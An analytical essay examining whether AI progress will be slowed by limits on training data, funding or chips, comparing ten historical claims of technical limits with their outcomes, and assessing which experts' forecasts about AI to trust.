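In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) projected that training sets would grow as large as the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They put the date slightly earlier if labs overtrain their models, using more text per parameter than is most efficient for training. Labs do this because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

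How soon a lab runs out depends heavily on that choice. With D tokens and k tokens per parameter, the usual six FLOP per parameter per token give

$$\text{training compute} = \frac{6D^2}{k}$$

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on all of it once would take 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the fivefold trend, runs would reach that size around autumn 2028. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens for each parameter the model uses to process a token. A lab that kept that ratio would run out of text at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of today's largest runs. It could then train a larger model on the same text, but that model would be more expensive to run, so the first effect of a text shortage would be a higher price for answers.

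Labs can also increase the supply of training data. Filtering for quality may remove 80% of web text, but training on the rest ten times would still give twice the original number of tokens, although a model learns less from repeated text. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add roughly as much data as the text, though whether they help a model reason is much less certain.

Synthetic data, which models generate, could remove the data limit in fields where a program can check the output. Epoch AI guessed that producing good synthetic data would take about as much computation as training on it, doubling the total computation for a run. If the computation available for a run grows fivefold a year, that doubling means a delay of about five months. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, had already used roughly 100 times as much computation to generate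 its games as to train its network.

Training a model on its predecessor's text can make it worse than the predecessor when nobody can tell good output from bad. Reinforcement learning also needs a good way to check output. The data limit is therefore much weaker in mathematics and programming, where output is easier to check, than in fields like history or management, and the AI100 panel's concern about a shortage of high-quality data is more persuasive for fields of the second kind. The shortage hasn't yet shown up in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell faster in 2026, but OpenAI measured that loss on code.

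### Money

Anthropic's revenue is growing almost as fast as its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes the figures from the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, which turned a profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic would have made a profit without $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The company blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, another sign that chips are scarce.

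Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $214 billion of that is conditional or cancellable, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining roughly $680 billion equals ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow over time, but writes that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

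OpenAI depends more on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but at this rate OpenAI still needs more than $40 billion a year in outside funding. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors are still willing to fund it.

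Neither company seems about to run out of funding, but spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending on compute from almost $40 billion a year to about $640 billion, as much as the four largest cloud companies together expect to invest in 2026. Cheaper chips would help a little, but revenue would still have to grow about as fast as spending. Its quarterly growth has slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still 4.7-fold a year, so revenue is keeping pace for now.

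### Why growth usually slows before it stops

When one of these resources runs short, its price rises, and companies use less of it or look for substitutes. They can build a gas plant when the grid is slow to connect them, or train for longer when chips are scarce. Each adjustment takes money or time, so the first effect of a shortage is slower growth.

The stock of chips also keeps growing after sales level off. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold so far have about 1.67 times the computing power of the latest year's sales. If sales then stopped growing and no chips wore out, total computing power would rise by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. This is much slower than 2.5-fold growth, but training runs could continue to get larger.

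A chip supply shock could act much faster. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, largely in Taiwan, so a blockade, a war or a major earthquake could stop new supply almost at once. Total computing power would stay flat or fall, but the leading labs could still buy capacity from other users. A group of labs with a quarter of the world's chips could at most quadruple its computation this way, and only once, which would sustain fivefold annual growth for less than a year.

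A funding collapse could begin just as suddenly. If customers left Anthropic or investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, the companies' fixed payments would continue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter level. OpenAI's losses leave it more exposed. The existing chips would remain, and rental prices would probably fall, so surviving labs could train more cheaply for a while. Cancelled orders for new chips and sites would do the lasting damage.

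A permit freeze would take longer to have an effect. Large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). If a freeze in early 2027 spared projects already under way, most of its effect would come between 2028 and 2030. Companies would have time to move, unless the federal government or many states together imposed the freeze.

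### China as a present case

Chinese labs already work with much less computation than American ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, 7% corresponds to a lag of about 27 months. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. Huawei's best chips also use more energy for the same work.

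DeepSeek's V3 shows how a lab can adapt to scarcity. It was a better model than GPT-4 and took a sixth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's training, but it came out 21 months later. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, matching GPT-4 would have taken almost seven times less computation by then. Any good lab could therefore have expected most of the saving, and scarcity may have led to only a little extra ingenuity.

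Chinese labs have kept improving their models with far fewer chips, which suggests that a chip shortage would not halt progress completely. This is weaker evidence about what would happen if every lab faced the same shortage. Labs that are behind can learn from published methods and train on the output of stronger models, and both would help less if the leading labs slowed down too.

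## How earlier claims of a limit turned out

Experts have been predicting the end of progress in chips and neural networks for more than fifty years. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to give a rough estimate of how often such claims have turned out right.

The ten cases here are well-known claims that named a particular obstacle and that events have since tested, at least in part. They aren't a random sample. People retell failed forecasts that progress would end because they make good stories, but forget that correct ones, now textbook material, were ever forecasts. The list therefore includes correct claims that such collections usually omit. It leaves out Thompson and colleagues' claim about a $100 billion image classifier, because nobody tried to build it, and the complexity conjectures that were disproved in 2026, because disproving them has barely affected practical computing.

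### Chips that kept shrinking

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated where the trend would have to stop. A transistor's gate, which switches the current, sits on a thin insulating layer. Hoeneisen and Mead expected layers thinner than about 5 nanometres to fail, because electrons would pass straight through. They concluded that a chip could hold at most 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre, and that the industry would reach this limit within a decade if growth continued at the same rate.

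Nvidia's H100 has about 10¹⁰ transistors per square centimetre, at least 100 times Hoeneisen and Mead's limit. They had made no mistake in principle, since they wrote that their result covered only the silicon and silicon dioxide transistors of the day. Engineers first made the silicon dioxide insulating layer thinner than 5 nanometres and accepted some current leakage. In 2007 Intel switched to a different insulator, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer.

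Optical lithography, which uses light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon, has an even longer record of premature obituaries. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces them back to 1977. The smallest feature that a lens can print is

$$\text{feature size} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's size, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be 1, the shortest practical wavelength to be 240 nanometres and the largest usable aperture to be 0.167. That gives 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

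The formula was correct, but the numbers put into it came from practice at the time. A lens with a larger numerical aperture (NA) stays in focus over a smaller depth, about 0.5λ/NA². Manufacturers wanted this depth to be three times the feature size, which alone limited the aperture to 0.5/3, or 0.167. They later learned to work with a depth equal to the feature size, which allowed apertures of 0.5. Nikon and Canon designed lenses that experts had thought impossible, and better light-sensitive coatings lowered k₁.

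By 1994 the experts had moved their limit to about 0.2 microns and expected the industry to reach it within three or four years, but that forecast also failed. According to the physicist Goossens, k₁ is now below 0.30 for the most demanding layers. With k₁ at 0.30, 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.4, the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 0.04 microns, a thirty-fifth of the 1977 limit.

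Moore also misjudged the limit of optical lithography. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns, though he admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". Factories were already making 90-nanometre (0.09-micron) chips when Moore (2003) recalled, in *Keynote Transcript*, that he had also expected the limit to be a quarter of a micron.

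These mistakes were expensive. By Henderson's account, IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography, which, according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki, rested on the false assumption that optics could not get below 0.25 microns. Forecasters were also too optimistic about extreme ultraviolet light, the technology that eventually took over the finest layers. In 2002 the trade journalist Hogan reported that the industry expected it by the end of the decade. It had still not arrived when EE Journal covered it in 2014, and mass production began only around 2019.

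In 2005 Moore predicted that his law would last another 10 to 20 years, according to *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*. That period has ended, but it is hard to say whether he was right. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* reports that progress has been somewhat slower since about 2010 and that there is no agreement on when the law will stop applying, so this forecast is not among the ten.

### The limit that held

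Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them used no more power than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it in 1974. The power that a given area of chip uses for switching is

$$\text{power} \propto n\, C V^2 f$$

where n is the number of transistors, C the capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the clock speed. A new generation typically cut every length to 0.7 of its old value. That doubled n, lowered C to 0.7 and allowed f to rise by a factor of 1/0.7. If the voltage also fell to 0.7, V² halved and the power stayed the same. If the voltage stayed put, the power doubled.

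Leakage eventually stopped the voltage from falling, because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage lets far more current through when it is off. Dennard's 1974 paper had already pointed out that leakage wouldn't improve along with everything else. In a 1995 paper, he and two colleagues expected the problem to stay manageable until 2004, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor that year because it would have been too hard to cool, as Markov (2014) recounts in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. The match in dates was partly luck, since the 1995 paper's guidelines only ran to 2004.

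Clock speeds have barely moved since 2004. Intel's chips ran at 3.6 gigahertz that year and at 3.5 in 2014, according to Sperling's *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* (2014). The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that the performance of single processors was improving at a modest pace, "if at all".

Many experts missed this. Markov notes that the industry's consensus forecast was once 10 gigahertz for a generation of chips that reached only 3 to 4. In his 2003 speech, Moore called power and leakage a growing problem but saw no sign of processor performance slowing down. He also guessed that supply voltages would stop falling at around one volt, but warned that he had been wrong about other limits. He was nearly right about voltages, which fell from 12 volts to about one and have since fallen only to about 0.7.

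Because of the same leakage, the industry's 1999 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" at about 100 nanometres that could block further shrinking of transistors by 2005. The 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003, but that year Moore reported 90-nanometre chips in production. Leakage did stop clock speeds from rising, but transistors kept shrinking.

Computing performance kept rising because manufacturers put more processing units on each chip. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, half the clock speed of Intel's 2004 chip, but completes about 540,000 operations per clock cycle. Peak arithmetic speed grew by about 73% a year over two decades that include the stall in clock speeds.

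Not every program benefited. If a share p of a program's work can run in parallel, then Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from any number of processors to

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 95% parallel can never run more than 20 times as fast as it would on a single processor. The computer architect Hennessy (2020) blames this law for the end of the "easy" multicore era, and the National Research Council warned that new applications would stall unless parallel programming spread. Neural networks avoided this limit because nearly all the work of training them can run in parallel. Deep learning probably succeeded partly because it suited parallel chips, which were still improving.

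### Why a limit on one part rarely stops the whole

Markov's explanation is that most limits are either loose or avoidable. Limits from basic physics are too distant to matter much in practice. Two such calculations put the end of Moore's law 150 and 600 years away, while the industry estimated 10 to 20. Limits on particular technologies are much closer, but they depend on assumptions that engineers can change.

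By the usual formula for the diffraction limit, 193-nanometre light and a lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4 should produce a spot no smaller than 193/2.8, or 69 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used this light for chip generations from 45 down to 22 nanometres. They calculated how the image would blur and distorted the mask, the template for the pattern, so that the blurred image came out as intended. The diffraction limit still held, but printing a chip didn't require a perfect image of the mask.

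Total computation can also keep growing quickly when one of its components reaches a limit. Suppose the total is the product of five factors, such as the number of chips and the operations each performs per clock cycle, and that each factor grows by 15% a year. The total then doubles every year. If one factor stops growing, the total still grows by 75% a year.

That reasoning fails when everything must pass through the same bottleneck. Markov found that reasonably tight limits are rare, and he singles out one on communication. Suppose a flat machine, however large, must finish a computation in t steps. Signals travel at a finite speed, so only units within a distance proportional to t can contribute to the answer. At most about t² units are that close, and each can do at most t steps of work, so together they can do at most about t³. A computation that requires T steps of work in total therefore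 takes at least about T^(1/3) steps of time, even with unlimited hardware. Stacking the units in three dimensions lowers this only to T^(1/4).

This makes Dettmers's argument about data movement better than most claims of a limit, because he chose the kind of limit that is hardest to avoid. The bound still allows a lot of parallelism. In a computation of 10²⁷ steps, up to 10¹⁸ can run at the same time, and the constants the bound omits depend on engineering.

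### Limits on neural networks

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed networks with only one layer of adjustable weights. The standard example of their weakness is that a single unit can't be made to switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must switch on when either input is on alone, so each weight must exceed t. The two weights together then also exceed t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

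A second layer solves the problem by combining "at least one is on" with "not both". Minsky and Papert knew this, but they guessed that research on deeper networks would prove "sterile". Many readers took their book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, and the field attracted little funding until the mid-1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way of training several layers. Historians disagree about how much of the slowdown the book caused, and the computers of the time would have held the field back anyway. But Henderson points out that a belief in limits can be self-fulfilling if it leads funders to put their money elsewhere, and this may be the clearest example in AI.

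In 2015, Dettmers argued that a technological singularity, in which AI progress runs away from human control, was unlikely this century because running the brain's algorithms would take at least 10²¹ FLOP per second. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that Dettmers had multiplied quantities he should have added. Dettmers's estimate treated every synapse (a connection between neurons) as interacting separately with every branch of the receiving neuron. Byrnes would add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses on 50 branches, that takes about 10,000 calculations instead of 500,000.

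Dettmers also multiplied by 25 to cover combinations of recent moments, but Byrnes thought a running record of the neuron's state would be enough. These and other corrections lowered the estimate by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes meant this only as a criticism and declined to give his own estimate.

Even 10²¹ turned out to be within reach. A million H100s provide it at peak speed, and chip companies now ship more than that in a single quarter. This doesn't fully refute the essay, because it also relied on the difficulty of connecting so many chips, and most of the century is still to come. But by 2021 Dettmers had made a stronger prediction that was clearly wrong, namely that chips would reach their physical limits within a couple of years and models would not improve much after that.

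A claim about money did much better. OpenAI found in 2018 that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford this growth. He put the cost of the largest experiment, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million, and allowed for computation getting cheaper. He estimated that a company willing to spend $20 billion could sustain the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the American government for 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend it to 10 years.

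The trend ended even sooner. GPT-3, in 2020, used about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied more than 400 times as much. By July 2025 the trend would have reached 10³¹ FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Carey was right that the growth couldn't last, but the trend ended while the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, so his spending ceilings didn't cause it to end. Training compute has since grown four- to fivefold a year, which was enough for models to keep improving rapidly.

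### Marcus's wall and the plateau of 2024

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. Its central argument, quoted in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), was that the scaling laws measured how well models predict words, not how well they understand, and were only observations that "might not hold forever".

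In early 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had proved him right. His best point is that the labs needed something besides more pretraining, since the newest gains came from letting models reason for longer. He was also right that models still invented facts and made reasoning mistakes. He is less convincing when he counts DeepSeek's R1 as a success for combining neural networks with explicit rules, an approach he had recommended in 2022. In R1, rules check some of the answers during training, but an ordinary transformer produces the answers.

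He also cited the lack of a system worthy of the name GPT-5, and OpenAI released a model with that name a few months later. He conceded that he had written the essay too soon, that there had been one more huge advance, and that he hadn't anticipated how well a research agent like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. His narrow claim that pretraining alone would not be enough has held up fairly well, but the claim in the essay's title has not, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also deep learning.

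His defence drew on reports from late 2024 that pretraining had reached a plateau. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* describes the most specific report, which came from The Information. OpenAI employees had said that the company's next model, Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at programming. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, the model that Coveney and Succi also found disappointing.

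The reports were right about pretraining, but that slowdown ended in early 2026, and METR's time horizon kept growing throughout. Obsolete judged the situation well, though it expected slower progress than AI achieved. It concluded that pretraining seemed to be levelling off, rather than deep learning as a whole, and that betting against further improvement would be unwise.

### A rough base rate

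| Claim | Date | Kind of limit | Was the limit on the component real? | Did overall progress slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are a dead end (common reading of *Perceptrons*) | 1969 | Theorem | Yes, for one layer | Yes, for over a decade |
| Transistor density levels off within a decade | 1972 | Device physics | Yes, for that design | No |
| Optical lithography ends near 1.4 microns | 1977 | Optics | No | No |
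| Leakage ends Dennard scaling | 1974, 1995 | Device physics | Yes | Yes for one-step-at-a-time programs, no for parallel ones |
| Conventional optics end at 0.18 microns | 1995 | Optics | No | No |
| Shrinking stops near 100 nanometres | 1999 | Device physics | Yes, leakage | No |
| The brain's computation is out of reach this century | 2015 | Hardware | Doubtful | No |
| Tenfold yearly growth in training compute must end | 2018 | Money | Yes | No |
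| Deep learning is hitting a wall | 2022 | Returns to scale | Partly | No |
| Pretraining has reached a plateau | 2024 | Returns to scale | Yes, for over a year | No |

Seven of the ten claims identified a limit that was at least partly real. Overall progress clearly slowed after one of them, and it slowed for some kinds of computing after another. With so few cases, a common way to avoid overconfidence is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

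$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

where k is the number of claims that came true out of n. This gives 17% if Dennard scaling counts as a failure and 25% if it counts as a success. The matching 90% intervals run from 3% to 36% and from 8% to 47%. A reasonable starting point is therefore about 20% that overall progress slows after a prominent claim of this kind, with anything from 5% to 45% defensible.

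People probably remember failed claims more often than correct ones, which makes that figure too low. If they are twice as likely to remember a failed claim, the true figure is about one in three rather than two in ten. The ten cases also provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because three involve leakage or thin insulators and two involve optics. The four most recent claims have had at most 11 years to come true.

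The number of failed forecasts also depends on how repeated ones are counted. Someone who predicted the end of optical lithography every year from 1977 would have been wrong about forty times before extreme ultraviolet light came into use for the finest layers. The table counts each separate argument once, which keeps repetition from inflating the number of failures but hides how badly forecasters did on timing.

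The rate should be higher when the limit on the component is well established. Both slowdowns followed claims of that kind, of which there were seven, so the same formula gives an estimate of 33%. This estimate doesn't measure how often progress slows without warning, as it did for people who expected 10-gigahertz processors.

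## Which experts to trust on which kind of limit

The base rate of about one in five is the same whoever makes the claim, but someone who has spent years measuring the wires on chips deserves more trust on claims about wires than on claims about the future of AI.

### What makes expert judgement reliable

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared research on many professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants tended to judge well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers tended to judge badly. He traced much of the difference to the work itself. Experts do well when similar cases keep coming up, when outcomes are fairly predictable and when they soon find out whether they were right.

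Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein admired the intuitions of firefighters and nurses. In a joint paper in 2009, they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and practice brings prompt, clear feedback. People also feel confident without these conditions, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Someone can also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another without noticing where the skill ends.

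A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check about 3,650 forecasts in ten years. An engineer who predicts the end of a chip technology might be able to check two or three predictions in a career, each one years after making it.

Disagreement among experts is a warning sign. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder what the word "expert" meant after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Dettmers and Fu both know GPUs in detail but disagree about how much improvement remains.

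In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how an outsider should choose between experts whose arguments are too technical to follow. He listed five things to consider: how well each side answers the other, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts, what interests they have, and how their past predictions turned out. He thought the last might be the most useful, because outsiders can check some predictions themselves, such as when an eclipse will occur. He also warned that extra supporters add little evidence if they only repeat one person's view.

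### What each profession knows

A claim that AI will soon slow down is correct only if some component has a real limit, nothing replaces that component in time, and AI depends on it heavily enough for the limit to slow it down. If the claim includes a date, the timing must also be right. Few people have practice judging all of these.

Chip designers know most about individual components. They simulate a design, manufacture it and measure the result, so a bad estimate of heat or delay shows up within a few years. They also know roughly what the next generation or two of chips will contain. But they have often misjudged how far engineers could improve an old technology or whether they could replace it, as Moore did with optical lithography. Their work also gives them no special knowledge of how much computation a given ability requires.

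Dettmers writes software for chips but doesn't design them, and his expertise is uneven. He has run tens of thousands of experiments on number formats, and his account of data movement is the best part of his essay. But his record on dates is poor, as his failed forecast of 2021 shows. A reader can accept most of what he writes about memory and largely ignore his forecast of when scaling will end.

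Complexity theorists get excellent feedback on their proofs, because other theorists or a program such as Lean can check each step. We can therefore trust them when they say that a conclusion follows from an assumption. The assumption itself can go unproved for decades and still turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026. It is also partly an engineering question whether a theorem about a single pass through a transformer matters to someone using an agent with a code interpreter.

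Machine-learning researchers can often test an idea within days or weeks, so they know well how current methods perform at the sizes they have tried, but few have tried the largest sizes. A university group with 64 H100s could use about 7 × 10²² FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation, while Grok 4 took roughly 7,000 times as much. When such a group says that returns are about to vanish at the frontier, it is extrapolating over almost four orders of magnitude of compute.

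Lab leaders see the results of unreleased models and know how many chips they have ordered. Their word should therefore count for more than anyone else's on what the next model can do and how large the next training run will be, though outsiders usually can't check the evidence. It should count for much less on what will happen in ten years. Even people inside the labs misjudge the pace of progress. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, one signatory writes that progress still surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions.

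Professional forecasters have the opposite strengths. The best of them, called superforecasters, earned the title by accurately predicting many events whose outcomes were soon known, so they have had the feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe. They are good at using base rates and avoiding overconfidence, but most know little about chips or model training.

Forecasters' skill may not carry over to questions about limits. Traditional forecasting questions ask whether something will happen, but questions about limits are usually conditional, such as how fast AI will improve if GPUs stop getting cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how much of this skill carries over to other kinds, including conditional ones. We therefore don't yet know how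 far to trust an AI forecaster on when scaling will end.

### What the surveys asked

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, in which 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

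The 76% probably doesn't describe all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the share that chose AGI was in that range, the 76% is out of about 150 to 260 people, who may have picked the topic because they had strong views on it.

The wording is a bigger problem, because the question gives no date and asks about reaching AGI, which could remain out of reach through many years of large gains. Someone who expected progress to stop in 2026 would have answered "unlikely", and so would someone who expected ten more years of rapid progress and then a need for one new idea. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only months before the report came out, and a respondent could have treated reinforcement learning on long chains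 of reasoning as more scaling or as something new. The answer is evidence that many researchers doubted one route to AGI, but it is very weak evidence about whether a limit is near.

The same survey suggests that many respondents thought symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules of logic, were what was missing. About 62% of those who answered the question on reasoning estimated that such methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. Since then, language models have proved famous open conjectures. A symbolic checker verified many of those proofs, so the respondents were not entirely wrong, but the models found the arguments.

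In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at the leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. On a similar-sounding question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names such framing effects as a main weakness of expert surveys. It adds that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to respond.

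The dates also depend on how analysts combine the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For example, if three people put the chance of an event at 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 20% but the average is 38%.

The latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, 29 years away. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician at Anthropic in November.

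A panel run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute is more informative because it asks many questions about what will happen by a given date and repeats some of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median estimate among its 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or higher and another quarter 30% or lower.

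In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every desk job at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it did arrive, expected it in 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive moves the even-odds date to roughly 2057. The experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. The institute had earlier corrected its account of another question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

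That date is no earlier than the one experts gave more than a decade ago. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The definitions and respondents differ, but if such dates followed progress closely, we would expect years of unusually fast progress to have made them earlier.

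The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%, come closest to measuring whether experts expect a slowdown. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The median expert also gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling only about every two and a half to three years after 2026.

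Together, the two answers imply that growth would become four or five times slower after 2026, though nobody had asked the experts about a limit. Some experts may not have compared their two answers, and the two medians may come from different people. The slowdown didn't begin in the survey period. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the growth experts had expected by December had already happened.

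### How the forecasts have turned out

Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

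Todd made the same mistake as the experts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most predictions. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed scores would rise by equal amounts, although a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

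The groups underestimated what models can do but were much better at predicting economic effects. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now. A good record of predicting models' abilities therefore doesn't guarantee a good record of predicting their effect on the world, or vice versa.

An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about technology and catastrophic risks, and in September 2025 it published a study of the short-term forecasts' accuracy. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. One of the four was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance,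 as Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage seems to have been specific to AI.

Older predictions missed in the other direction. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some made as early as the 1950s. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions, and like predictions that had already failed. More than a third put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's criteria and concluded that predicting AI has most of the features that make expert judgement bad, above all the lack of feedback.

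Lab leaders and prominent scientists have also predicted advances too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five well-known forecasts by September, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects highly publicized predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd counts it as a small error. These differences largely explain why the two reach different verdicts on company leaders.

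The whole record is short and selective. Todd's scores cover 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress would look good. His questions are also correlated. A stronger model raises scores in mathematics and programming at the same time, so ten such successes may amount to only two or three independent ones. Many of the questions concern benchmarks, where AI has improved most quickly. None of these records shows whether anyone can recognise a real limit in advance, because AI didn't reach one during the period.

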